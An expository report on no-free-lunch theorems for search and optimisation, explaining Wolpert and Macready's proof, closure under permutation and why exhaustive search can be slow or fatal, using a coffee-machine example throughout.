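# No-free-lunch theorems and the limits of exhaustive search

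## Two ways in which exhaustive search can be the wrong strategy

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results that limit how well a general search or machine learning method can do without knowledge of the problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the best-known one for search: all methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average over every possible problem on a finite set of options. The name refers to the idea that a method's good results on some problems are offset by bad results on others.

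In this literature, search means trying options whose values nobody knows beforehand, in the hope of finding a good one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where a chemist looks for the mixture that offers patients the best chance of recovery and every experiment is expensive. Trying every mixture can be the wrong strategy, even though it is the obvious cautious choice for a chemist who knows nothing about them. There may be too many mixtures to test, and one of them may kill whoever takes it.

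### The parts of a search

Suppose someone moves into a flat with a coffee machine that has three unlabelled on/off switches. The switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, which form the *search space* X, of size |X| = 8. Each setting makes coffee of a certain quality, say from 0 to 10. The *objective function* f assigns each setting its quality, and the new tenant does not know f. An *evaluation* is one test of a setting, in which she brews a cup, tastes it and learns the setting's value.

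A *search algorithm* is a rule that picks the next untested setting from the results so far. "Flip one switch at a time and keep the change if the coffee improves" is such a rule. So is "go through the settings in a fixed order and ignore the taste". *Exhaustive search* means testing until no setting is left, or until the tenant knows that she has found the best one. (A cup worth 10 would settle the matter early, since the scale ends there.)

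There are two common ways to score her efforts. A *performance measure* is a score computed from the sequence of values she has seen, such as the best of the first four cups or the number of cups she brewed before the best one. A policy is a rule for how to act, and *regret* is the value she loses by not following the best policy for her environment. If the best setting is worth 9 and she settles for one worth 6, her regret grows by 3 points every morning and reaches 300 after a hundred.

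Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so if the tenant forgets that she has tried a setting and brews it again, it still counts once. They do count every new setting she tries before choosing a move, so trying all three neighbours of her current setting and moving to the best takes three evaluations. Their results concern only the values seen, not clock time or any other resource. The algorithm is also a "black-box" method. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) explains that such a method receives the history of values but cannot look inside the objective function, just as the tenant may taste the coffee but may not open the machine or look up the manual.

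### Why the worst case is easy and expensive

A *worst-case guarantee* for a search algorithm holds for every objective function, while an *average-case guarantee* concerns the mean result over many functions, weighted by their probabilities. If T(f) is the number of evaluations the algorithm needs to find the best option for a function f, and P(f) is the probability of f, then the worst-case number of evaluations is the largest T(f) over all the functions considered, and the average-case number is the sum of P(f) × T(f) over those functions.

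Exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the best option within |X| evaluations, and no deterministic rule has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose a rule never repeats a test, and every option it tests is worth 0 until only one remains. The last option could still be worth 1, in which case the rule doesn't find the best option until evaluation number |X|. A function that is 1 at one option and 0 everywhere else is called a needle function. For every deterministic rule, there is a needle function on which it doesn't find the best option before evaluation number |X|.

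AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* quotes a comment by David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that under worst-case assumptions the problem is "so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search already meets the standard. Progress therefore requires average-case evaluation, which he considers harder. The explainer adds that problems become easy again at the opposite extreme, when they are very specialised, as with tic-tac-toe.

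Exhaustive search is "easy" in Dalrymple's sense that nobody has to think hard to find the method, but running it can take very long. A machine with 30 switches has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 settings. Testing one setting a second, day and night, takes about 34 years. At a more realistic two minutes a cup, it takes about four thousand years. One more switch doubles both times.

Testing the settings in random order helps a little. The one good setting of a needle function is then equally likely to turn up at any position, so the expected number of tests is (1 + 2 + … + |X|)/|X| = (|X| + 1)/2. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), no black-box method has a lower expected number of tests across all the needle functions, because the searcher learns nothing about where the needle is until she hits it. For n switches the formula gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5, and *Choosing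 the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that this rules out a fast solution by hill climbing, evolutionary algorithms (which imitate natural selection) or any other black-box technique. With 30 switches the expected number is still 536,870,912.5 tests, which would take about 17 years at one a second.

Stopping early loses the guarantee. A tenant who gives up after a million tests has covered less than 0.1 per cent of the settings, and in the worst case every cup she drank was worth 0 and the good one was among the rest. The same is true of any other deterministic method limited to the same number of tests. The worst-case standard therefore fails to separate good methods from bad ones. With enough evaluations to test everything, all non-repeating methods succeed, and with fewer, none can guarantee anything. This is a good reason to follow Dalrymple and look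 at averages. But taking an average requires choosing a set of functions and a weight for each, and most of the argument over no-free-lunch theorems is about those choices.

### Fugu and oysters

All of this assumes that the searcher survives each test. In 2009, a writer using the name whpearson questioned that assumption in *Winning is Hard*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post adapts a game about choosing meals from the appendix of Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). The worst outcome in the original game was a bad soufflé, and whpearson made the stakes "a bit harsher and more realistic".

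A diner is choosing between oysters and fugu. She wants a tasty meal that won't kill her or make her sick. She has never eaten either dish and does not know that fugu is pufferfish, which can be poisonous. Other shellfish have made her ill before, so she gives oysters a low expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In fact, the oysters are fine and have a utility of 1 for her, while the fugu is badly prepared and kills anyone who eats it.

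If she simply picks the dish with the higher expected utility, she orders the fugu, because her past experience of bad shellfish counts against the oysters and she has no experience that counts against the fugu. She can't correct her estimate afterwards because the meal kills her. Whpearson concluded that economic rationality is not enough to win in such a case. One also needs a decent source of knowledge, which is hard to get.

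Several readers thought this amounted to little more than saying that good decisions need information. One replied that a rational diner would estimate the value of the unknown dish from her experience of unknown dishes in restaurants of that type. That estimate would usually serve her well. Here it would kill her, but the reader did not consider this a failure of rationality. Whpearson answered that it was still a failure, whether or not it was irrational. He named the decisions to switch on the Large Hadron Collider and to create AI as modern cases in which nobody can look up the answer.

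The critics have a point about the single meal, because it is hard to name a better way to choose given only what the diner knows. But their remedy of consulting her own record of unfamiliar dishes is weaker than it looks, because the record includes only dishes she survived. It would look much the same whether lethal dishes were very rare or merely uncommon.

Another reader took the example more seriously, writing that it is provably impossible to win "across all possible math structures", so the fugu problem "can be considered one instance of a no free lunch theorem". The reader added that one might still win in the actual world, as long as it is not designed to thwart one's efforts. Whpearson did not accept the label. He said no-free-lunch theorems are about how every search method finds the best option last on some problems. He was talking about problems "where exhaustive search is something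 you don't want to do", such as finding out what happens when you stick a knife into your heart or jump into a bonfire. He added that such problems plainly exist in real life, whereas it is harder to show that any specific agent faces the problems in the theorems. The reader agreed about the knife example but kept the label, arguing that the theorems can be read as being about optimization in general, with some fine print called "almost no free lunch".

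Whpearson's summary of the theorems is slightly inaccurate. He describes a worst-case fact about needle functions, that every search finds the best option last on some problem, whereas Wolpert and Macready's theorem compares averages. The difference he was trying to identify is still real, and their definitions show it. In their framework, an algorithm uses the tests made so far to choose an untested option, and it can continue until none remain. A terrible value may lower a score, but it never prevents the next test.

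### Slow search and fatal search

An exhaustive search can be slow, meaning that it would succeed if the searcher had enough time. It can also be fatal, meaning that some test destroys the searcher, or leaves her unable to go on, before she can use what she has learned. Extra time does not help in the fatal case, and faster testing makes it worse because the searcher reaches the deadly option sooner.

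They also depend on different features of the problem. Suppose a menu has one excellent dish, which the diner will recognise at the first bite, k lethal dishes, and any number of harmless, dull ones. She tries the dishes in random order and stops at the excellent one. She survives if it comes before all k lethal dishes, which has probability 1/(k + 1). With one lethal dish she has an even chance, whether the menu lists two dishes or a billion. The length of the menu affects only how long the search takes. If she cannot recognise the excellent dish when she tastes it, she has to try the whole menu to be sure, and a single lethal dish is then certain to kill her.

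Most bad outcomes are recoverable. An oyster that makes the diner ill ruins her evening but teaches her something, and ordinary trial and error consists largely of such mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), a paper on artificial agents that must explore to learn, makes the same distinction when describing how parents let children explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Its main result is that agents that explore enough to guarantee optimal behavior in the long run will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if their environment is difficult enough.

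### Trivial and non-trivial limits

The importance of a no-free-lunch result is a separate issue from its truth. McDermott reports that some researchers have compared the original theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove, while others consider it trivial. TU Berlin's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* describe it as "an almost trivial theorem" that is difficult to interpret. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* objects mainly to averaging over all possible universes. Every gain in one universe is matched by a loss in another, but people live in only one, and it is far more ordered than a random arrangement of atoms.

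For the coffee machine, with eight settings and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, such an average covers 11⁸ = 214,358,881 possible objective functions. In most of them, quality varies between settings with no pattern. On a real machine, one switch might control the temperature and another the amount of water, so a few cups would reveal something about the rest. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in general, weighting all functions equally puts the great majority of the weight on functions that are random or nearly so. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the equal weighting as a tool for proving results about other weightings and for comparing algorithms, and does not defend it as a description of the world.

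Because of this complaint, this report calls a no-free-lunch result *non-trivial* if it limits every search or learning method on problems that are structured, simple or few in number, and *trivial* if it holds only for an average over all conceivable problems. The Berlin slides use "trivial" differently, and seem to mean that the theorem is easy to prove. Under the definition used here, a result with a two-line proof can still be non-trivial.

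Search can be hard even within a small class of functions that are easy to describe. On 30 switches there are 2³⁰ needle functions, a tiny fraction of the 2 to the power 2³⁰ functions that take only the values 0 and 1, and naming a needle function's one good setting describes it completely. Yet every method needs about half a billion tests on average to find that setting. Some real problems also have this shape. For example, a well-made combination lock gives no feedback until the whole combination is right.

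The fugu problem also qualifies if the diner has to eat one of the dishes and has no information about either. There are two possible cases, one in which the fugu is deadly and one in which the oysters are, and both are as simple as a problem can be. Any rule for choosing a dish leads to her death in one of them. In this sense, the reader who called the example an instance of no free lunch had a reasonable argument, although the 1997 theorem does not cover tests that the searcher does not survive.

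## The original no-free-lunch theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready's theorem compares search algorithms over every possible objective function on a finite search space X. Let Y be the finite set of values an option can have, such as whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 for a cup of coffee. Each of the |X| options can have any of the |Y| values, so there are |Y|^|X| functions, and the theorem weights them equally.

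Take any two algorithms that never repeat a test, any number of evaluations and any performance measure. According to the theorem, each possible score occurs on equally many functions for both algorithms. To put this in symbols, call the algorithms a and b, and let V(a, f, m) be the sequence of values that a sees in its first m evaluations of f. Let c be the performance measure. Then for every score k,

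|{f : c(V(a, f, m)) = k}| = |{f : c(V(b, f, m)) = k}|

where the bars mean "the number of functions such that". This is equivalent to the version that Igel and Toussaint give in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

A tenant finds a cup worth at least 9 among her first four on 118,299,280 of the 214,358,881 possible functions for the three-switch machine. This number is the same whatever method she uses to choose the four settings. Because the theorem covers every score, any two methods also have the same mean, median and worst score.

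### Three options and two values

The theorem is easy to check by hand for a coffee machine with one dial. Suppose the dial has three positions, A, B and C, and each position makes coffee that is either good (1) or bad (0). There are then 2³ = 8 possible functions from position to quality.

One search algorithm tests A, B and C in that order, regardless of the results. Another, which is adaptive, tests C first, then A if C was good or B if C was bad. The table lists the results each one gets.

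| Values at A, B, C | Fixed order sees | Adaptive rule sees | Fixed order finds a 1 within two tests | Adaptive rule finds a 1 within two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
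| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |

The fixed order and the adaptive rule each find a good cup within two tests on six of the eight functions. Both fail on the first function, which has no good cup. The fixed order also fails when only C is good, and the adaptive rule fails when only A is good. Responding to what it has seen gives the adaptive rule no advantage because, over these eight functions, the quality at C has no connection with the quality at A or B.

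The two columns of sequences contain the same eight sequences in a different order. The proof consists of showing that this always happens.

### The proof

Suppose a deterministic algorithm runs until it has tested every option, producing a sequence of |X| values, and that two functions, f and g, lead to the same sequence. The algorithm tests the same option first in both cases because it has no results yet. The two sequences begin with the same value, so f and g agree at that option. Since the first result is the same for both functions, the algorithm also chooses the same second option, where f and g must agree again. The same reasoning applies to every remaining option, so f and g agree everywhere and are the same function. Two different functions therefore always lead to different sequences.

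There are |Y|^|X| functions and equally many possible sequences of |X| values. Since no two functions produce the same sequence, every sequence occurs exactly once, whatever the algorithm.

After m evaluations, any given sequence of m values can continue in |Y|^(|X| − m) ways, so the algorithm produces that sequence on exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions. If the search stops there, its performance score depends only on those m values. The number of functions with score k is therefore the number of sequences with score k multiplied by |Y|^(|X| − m). Neither factor depends on the algorithm, which proves the theorem.

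The figure for the three-switch machine also comes from this. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible openings of four cups, and 9⁴ = 6,561 of them contain nothing better than an 8. The other 8,080 openings each occur on 11⁴ functions, so together they account for 8,080 × 14,641 = 118,299,280 functions.

Wolpert and Macready instead prove the theorem one test at a time. Yoo's lecture slides *No Free Lunch Theorem* summarise their argument. Any particular first value y occurs on |Y|^(|X| − 1) functions. Each further test divides the number of functions that match a chosen sequence of values by |Y|, because only one of the |Y| possible next values continues the sequence. TU Berlin's slides call the original proof "overly complicated" and replace it with a few lines about independent random values.

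Jansen (2012), in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, states the theorem for one performance measure, the number of distinct evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a given goal. On average over all functions, that number is the same for every black-box algorithm, whatever the goal.

### Algorithms that toss coins

The same result holds for the many search methods that make some of their choices at random. Suppose we toss all the coins such a method needs before the first test and record the results. For any given list of results, the method behaves like a deterministic algorithm, so the proof above applies to it. A randomised algorithm is therefore a random choice among deterministic algorithms that all have the same distribution of scores, and it has that distribution too.

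In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) state the result in terms of probability. If the function is chosen at random, with every function equally likely, and the algorithm can also make random choices, then any two algorithms have the same probability of obtaining a particular sequence of m values. That probability is 1/|Y|^m, where |Y| is the number of possible values. Wolpert and Macready note that most seemingly random computer programs are deterministic anyway, because a starting number, the seed, determines all their "random" numbers.

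Under the theorem, every search method that never tests an option twice performs the same on average as testing the options in random order, no matter how carefully the method was designed.

The condition about repeats matters. Suppose a forgetful tenant with the three-position dial picks a position at random for each of two cups. With probability 1/3 she picks the same position twice and finds a good cup on only four of the eight functions. Otherwise she finds one on six. Her average is 5⅓ functions, compared with six for a tenant who remembers her first position and avoids it. Marshall's *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) includes a general result that methods that revisit options always do worse than methods that enumerate them. McDermott points out that any repeating algorithm can be made non-repeating by keeping a record of past results.

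### Going uphill and going downhill

Hill climbing is a search that moves towards better neighbouring options, and hill descending moves towards worse ones. Wolpert and Macready say in their introduction that, contrary to what one would expect, hill climbing does not do better in most cases when the goal is a high value.

A dial with five positions controls the taste of a coffee, which is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. A climber and a descender both test position 3, which scores 6, and then position 4, which scores 8. The climber goes on to position 5 because the scores are rising in that direction, and the descender turns back to position 2 for the same reason. Positions 1, 2 and 5 are still untested, so 11³ = 1,331 functions fit the two known scores. Position 5 has each score from 0 to 10 on exactly 121 of these functions, and so does position 2. Averaged over all 1,331 functions,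 the third cup therefore scores 5 for both searchers.

Suppose the values along the dial are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The climber's third cup is worth 10 and the descender's is worth 4. Swapping the values at positions 2 and 5 gives 2, 10, 6, 8 and 4, and now the descender gets the 10. Only the first dial looks like something a manufacturer might build, but both count equally in the average.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* explains the same point with dice. If a separate die roll determines each value of the function, knowing some of the values does not help in guessing another. Hill climbing relies on neighbouring options having related values, but over the set of all functions those values are unrelated.

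Two search methods can perform equally well over all functions without winning equally often. In an earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm outperforms another on some functions then, "loosely speaking", the other outperforms it on exactly as many others. The qualification is necessary, as the three-position dial shows when the fixed orders A, B, C and B, C, A are compared by the number of tests each makes up to the first good cup. The order B, C, A is faster on three functions, by one test each time. The order A, B, C is faster on only two, but by two tests on one and one test on the other, so each order saves three tests in total.

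In this example, A, B, C sometimes wins by two tests and never loses by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call such an imbalance a "head-to-head minimax distinction" between algorithms. Their own example proves that the theorem permits it, but they say they don't know how common it is. So two methods with the same average can still differ for someone who cares how badly a method can lose to a rival.

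If a method beats random search on some set of functions, it must do worse than random search on average over the rest. McDermott explains that it need not do worse on each of them. In his informal picture, a few functions have patterns that help the method and a few have patterns that mislead it, but most have no pattern, and on those it does about as well as random search.

### How long the search takes

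Since all methods tie, one can work out how long a search takes by studying whichever method is easiest to analyse. Suppose exactly n of the |X| options are best. Igel and Toussaint report that any non-repeating algorithm, averaged over all functions of this kind, needs

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1)

evaluations to reach one of the best options.

The formula holds because every sequence of values occurs exactly once. The functions with n best options correspond to the sequences with n best values, and across these sequences the best values are equally likely to occupy any n places. The best values divide the other |X| − n values into n + 1 gaps, some of which may be empty. By symmetry, each gap has the same average length, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The searcher works through the first gap and then needs one more test to reach a best value, so adding 1 to the average length gives the formula.

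On the three-switch machine with two best settings, this comes to (8 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 3 cups. With one best setting it is 4.5 cups, which matches the earlier result for needle functions. On the 30-switch machine, at one test a second, the average search takes about 17 years with one best setting. With a thousand, it takes 1,073,741,825/1,001, or about 1.07 million tests, which is a little over twelve days. With a million, it takes about 1,074 tests, or 18 minutes. For large n the average is close to |X|/n, so the search time depends on how rare the best options are, and even a huge space can be searched quickly if enough of its options are among the best.

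The formula counts the tests until the searcher first reaches a best option. If no cup on her machine is worth 10, she can't be certain she has reached a best option until she has tried all the other settings.

The functions in the theorem's average are not especially hard to search. After m cups, the share of functions on which the tenant still hasn't tasted a 10 is (10/11)^m, because ten of the eleven possible scores are lower. After 30 cups that share is under 6 per cent, so each method finds a perfect cup within 30 tests on about 94 per cent of the functions for the 30-switch machine, which has more than a billion settings. The theorem makes all methods equal, but they can all still do well. Wolpert and Macready suggest using figures like this as a benchmark, because there is little reason to think a method suits a problem if its best result so far doesn't improve faster than this average.

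### An adversary who invents the values

Culberson (1998), in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, gave a version of the theorem that doesn't require imagining a list of all functions. He compared blind search to a scene in the film *UHF* in which a blind man repeatedly gives a Rubik's cube a random twist and asks his friend "Is this it?", with the friend's answers as his only information.

In Culberson's version, an adversary inside the black box builds the objective function as the search proceeds. Each time the searcher tests a new option, the adversary picks a value at random from Y and records it. If the searcher tests that option again, the adversary returns the recorded value. The searcher can't distinguish this from testing a function that existed all along. Once she has tested every option, the adversary has built a complete function, and all |Y|^|X| possible functions are equally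 likely.

The proof is then short. The adversary draws each new value without considering which option the searcher asked about, so her choices can't affect the sequence of values she receives. Two searchers with different methods therefore get sequences with the same probability distribution, and any score based on the values has the same expected result for both.

The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* prefers Culberson's formulation, in which an adversary chooses the function's values by rolling dice, to the usual one and calls it "equivalent if not stronger". "Equivalent" is accurate, because the dice give every function the same probability. An adversary who could choose values freely would lead instead to the worst-case argument about needle functions, which is a different result.

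Culberson also used the adversary to work out how many functions a method can solve quickly. Suppose every setting of the 30-switch machine makes coffee of a different quality, so that exactly one is best. The adversary is equally likely to return the top value at any point in the search, so any method that tests a million settings will find the best one on 1,000,000/2³⁰ of the functions, or just under 0.1 per cent. A designer can influence which functions belong to that 0.1 per cent but can't increase the share.

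Relabelling the options doesn't help on average either. Programmers sometimes use a Gray code, which numbers the switch settings so that consecutive settings differ by a single switch. This can make a particular function easier to search. But relabelling only rearranges the set of all functions, and Culberson concluded that applying such a code without knowledge of the problem gives no expected improvement.

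### What does not follow from the theorem

The theorem gives no reason to avoid exhaustive search. Testing the options in a fixed order is a non-repeating algorithm, so it ties with the most sophisticated method after any number of tests. If all functions were equally likely, a tenant working down a list of settings would lose nothing by ignoring how the coffee tasted when she chose the next setting. Any case against trying everything has to rest on the cost or danger of the tests, or on knowledge of the problem that a better method could use.

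The theorem also compares methods only after equal numbers of tests, so it doesn't show how many tests to make. If coffee beans cost money, a tenant who stops at her first perfect cup does better than one who goes on to brew a cup at every remaining setting.

The theorem does not imply that real problems are uniformly distributed. The proof counts functions, which gives no information about which ones people will meet. Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not have a uniform distribution. They also noted that some other distributions give the same result. One of their examples takes a fixed list of values and assigns them to the options in every possible way, which produces a set of functions closed under permutation.

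They thought the theorem still mattered for problems with structure, because the searcher must know what the structure is and choose a method that uses it. A method designed for one kind of structure may do badly on another. They supported this with a second theorem, which averages over all probability distributions on functions instead of over the functions themselves. Under this average, all algorithms again perform equally well.

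Their warning is sound for someone who knows only that her problem has some structure. But the second average is open to the same objection as the first, because there is no more reason to treat all distributions alike than to treat all functions alike. A tenant who tries neighbouring settings first is assuming, perhaps without ever having put it into words, that similar settings make similar coffee, which is reasonable for coffee machines. McDermott similarly argues that existing general-purpose methods may be specialised to the kinds of problem people want to solve, even when nobody has adapted them to the problem at hand.

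## When the theorem holds exactly and when it holds approximately

The original theorem gives equal weight to every possible function. Search algorithms also tie on many smaller sets of functions, but not all. Jansen gives the simplest exception, a set that contains a single function. An algorithm that happens to test that function's best option first beats one that tests it later. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that if the functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*.

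A permutation of a function shuffles its values among the options. A set of functions is closed under permutation if it contains every function made by shuffling one of its members. For example, a coffee machine with two switches has four settings. If each setting makes either good coffee (1) or bad coffee (0), there are sixteen possible functions, which fall into five groups according to how many settings make good coffee.

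| Good settings | Functions | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 4 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 6 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 4 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 |

Shuffling never changes the number of good settings, and it can turn any function in a row into any other in that row. A closed set therefore consists of complete rows. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) uses the same sixteen functions as an example. The four functions with one good setting form a closed set, and adding 0000 keeps it closed. If 1100 is added instead, the set is no longer closed, because the other five functions with two good settings are missing.

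With more than two values, a function's histogram lists how many options have each value. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, prove that two functions have the same histogram exactly when one is a shuffle of the other. Every closed set is therefore made up of complete groups of functions that share a histogram, like the rows of the table.

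### The proof as a card game

Culberson's adversary, who rolls a die for each new value, can also explain why algorithms tie on a closed set. As McDermott points out, the adversary only has to draw from the values not yet used. Suppose he writes the values of one function on cards, one card for each option, and shuffles the deck. Each time the searcher tests a new option, he deals her the next card. Every way of assigning the cards to the options is equally likely, so she is searching a random function from one histogram group. As with the die, her choices can't affect the sequence of values she sees, so any two algorithms tie within the group. They also tie on any set of complete groups.

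Conversely, algorithms don't all tie on a set that isn't closed. Such a set contains some function f but lacks one of its shuffles, g. Let algorithm a test the options in a fixed order, and let s be the sequence of values it finds on f. Let algorithm b test the options in the order that would produce s on g. Score a search 1 if it finds exactly the sequence s, and 0 otherwise. Algorithm a scores 1 only on f. Algorithm b would score 1 only on g, which the set lacks, so it scores 0 on every function in the set.

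For example, suppose exactly one position on a three-position dial makes good coffee, and it is either A or B. A tenant who tests A, B and C in order sees "good, bad, bad" if A is the good position, but a tenant who starts with C never sees that sequence because C is always bad.

In this example the score is close to something a tenant might care about, a good first cup. In general the score is contrived, since nobody judges a search by whether it reproduces one particular list of values. The proof needs only one such measure to break the tie, and that measure may have no practical interest.

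### Functions that are not equally likely

Real problems are rarely all equally likely, so Igel and Toussaint extended the result to arbitrary distributions. All algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if the distribution is *block-uniform*, meaning that a function's probability depends only on its histogram. McDermott credits Streeter, English, and Neil and Woodward with independent proofs.

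In the card game, the adversary now has several decks. He picks one at random, with any probabilities he likes, then shuffles and deals as before. The algorithms tie for each deck, so they tie whatever those probabilities are. For the converse, suppose f has probability 0.3 and its shuffle g has probability 0.1. Then, of the two algorithms from the proof above, a produces the sequence s with probability 0.3 and b produces it with probability 0.1, so they no longer tie.

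A searcher can learn something under a block-uniform distribution, but what she learns doesn't help her choose which option to try next. Suppose a coffee machine with eight settings has either one good setting or six, and the two cases are equally likely. Two bad cups in a row have probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/28 in the second, so she can then be 21/22 sure that only one setting is good. She may reasonably decide to buy another machine. If she keeps testing this one, every untested setting is still equally likely to be good.

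An older sufficient condition, due to English, required the values of different options to be independent and identically distributed. Block-uniformity is a weaker condition. For example, if a machine has exactly one good setting, a tenant who finds it knows that all the others are bad, so the values are not independent. All search orders still tie if the good setting is equally likely to be anywhere.

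### How rare closed sets are

The table for the two-switch machine has five rows. A closed set contains either all of a row or none of it, so there are 2⁵ = 32 closed sets, or 31 without the empty set. The sixteen functions form 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets, so about one in 2,100 is closed.

In general, the number of histograms is the number of ways to divide |X| options among |Y| values, which is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). Igel and Toussaint conclude that the fraction of non-empty sets that are closed is

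(2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1)

With three switches and two values, there are nine histograms and 256 functions, so 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ sets of functions are closed under permutation, a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁴. A distribution picked at random from all possible distributions has probability zero of being block-uniform.

The rarity of closed sets doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies. McDermott makes this objection, citing Whitley and Watson's remark that any particular set of problems has a vanishingly small probability, including whichever set one cares about. Nobody obtains a set of problems by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each function, and most sets produced that way would be as patternless as most functions. Anyone who dismisses the original theorem because it weights all functions equally can't then rely on an argument that weights all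 sets of functions equally. Igel and Toussaint seem to have seen the difficulty, because they go on to ask whether the few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their answer uses the structure of real problems and is much more convincing.

### Why structure breaks the condition

In most real search spaces, some points are neighbours. On a dial, position 3 is next to position 4, and on a machine with switches, two settings are neighbours if they differ by one switch. A shuffle moves values without regard to which points are neighbours, so it can put any two values side by side.

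Suppose the tenant with the five-position dial knows that one step never changes the quality by more than 2 points. The set of functions she considers possible contains the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in that order but not the shuffle 2, 10, 6, 8 and 4, so it isn't closed under shuffling. Igel and Toussaint prove that the same is true for any limit on steepness smaller than the widest range of values of any function in the set. They take a function with that range and move its highest and lowest values onto neighbouring options, which breaks the limit. The same proof works if only one of the machine's controls has neighbouring settings, such as a strength dial alongside buttons in no particular order.

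A limit on the number of local optima, which are options better than all their neighbours, has the same effect. For example, if a three-switch machine makes good coffee whenever the first switch is on, four settings are good, and each has good neighbours, so none is a local optimum. Shuffling the values can instead make the coffee good whenever an even number of switches is on. Four settings are still good, but flipping any one switch spoils the coffee, so all four are local optima. With n switches, this "parity" function has 2ⁿ⁻¹ local optima, the largest possible number. A set that excludes such functions as unrealistic but includes smoother functions with the same histogram isn't closed under permutation.

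Jansen concludes that the theorem "does not hold in practice". This is right for exact ties over all measures if people's problems have such a limit, as most seem to.

Relabelling the cities in a travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, is too small a symmetry to give closure. Woodward and Neil argued that the theorem applies because relabelling turns one instance into another. McDermott replied that this confuses shuffling cities with shuffling the lengths of tours. Five cities can be visited in 5! = 120 orders and relabelled in 120 ways, but 120 lengths can be shuffled among those orders in 120! ways, a number with 199 digits. Nearly all of these shuffles produce lengths that no map could have.

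### What a broken condition is worth

If a set isn't closed, some search methods may do much better than others. Suppose the coffee on a three-position dial never gets worse as the tenant turns it from A to C. Only four functions remain, with values 000, 001, 011 and 111 at A, B and C. A tenant who starts at C finds a good cup on her first test for all three functions that have one. If she tests A, B and C in order, she needs three, two and one tests on those same functions. Because no other position can be better than C, a single test there gives her the same guarantee as exhaustive search.

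The gain can be enormous. Suppose the quality of the coffee on a 30-switch machine is the number of switches in their right positions, and the tenant doesn't know which positions are right. (McDermott discusses such a function, called Onemax.) She tests any setting and then flips the switches one at a time, keeping each change that improves the coffee. She reaches the best setting within 31 tests, whereas testing settings in random order takes more than half a billion tests on average.

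Not every broken condition gives an algorithm such an advantage. Suppose the tenant knows that the coffee either never gets worse or never gets better as she turns the three-position dial, but doesn't know which. This leaves six functions, 000, 001, 011, 111, 100 and 110. The set isn't closed, since 010 and 101 are missing. Yet every position is good on exactly three of the six, so all algorithms tie on the quality of the first cup. They differ slightly over two cups, since testing both ends finds a good cup on five functions and testing A and B finds one on four.

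If she knows only that her set isn't closed, she still can't tell whether to start at A or at C. Igel and Toussaint say that their results "do not quantify any differences", and that a broken condition ensures only the possibility of a "free appetizer". Marshall and his co-author Thomas Hinton explain that if a set isn't closed, at least one pair of algorithms differs on at least one performance measure. But the pair may be two methods nobody uses, and the measure may be the contrived one from the proof.

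### Distributions that are almost block-uniform

Even if no real distribution meets the condition exactly, a small violation can cause only a small difference in performance. To make this precise, let P be the true distribution of functions and Q a block-uniform one, and suppose the *total variation distance* between them is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of functions.

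Choose any outcome that depends on the values seen, such as "a good cup within ten tests". Let S(a) be the set of functions on which algorithm a achieves it, and S(b) the set on which b does. The theorem gives Q(S(a)) = Q(S(b)), so

P(S(a)) ≤ Q(S(a)) + ε = Q(S(b)) + ε ≤ P(S(b)) + 2ε

The same holds with a and b exchanged. The probabilities of any outcome under two algorithms therefore differ by at most 2ε. Averaging over the algorithms' random choices extends this bound to randomised algorithms. If scores lie between 0 and M, the two algorithms' average scores differ by at most 2εM.

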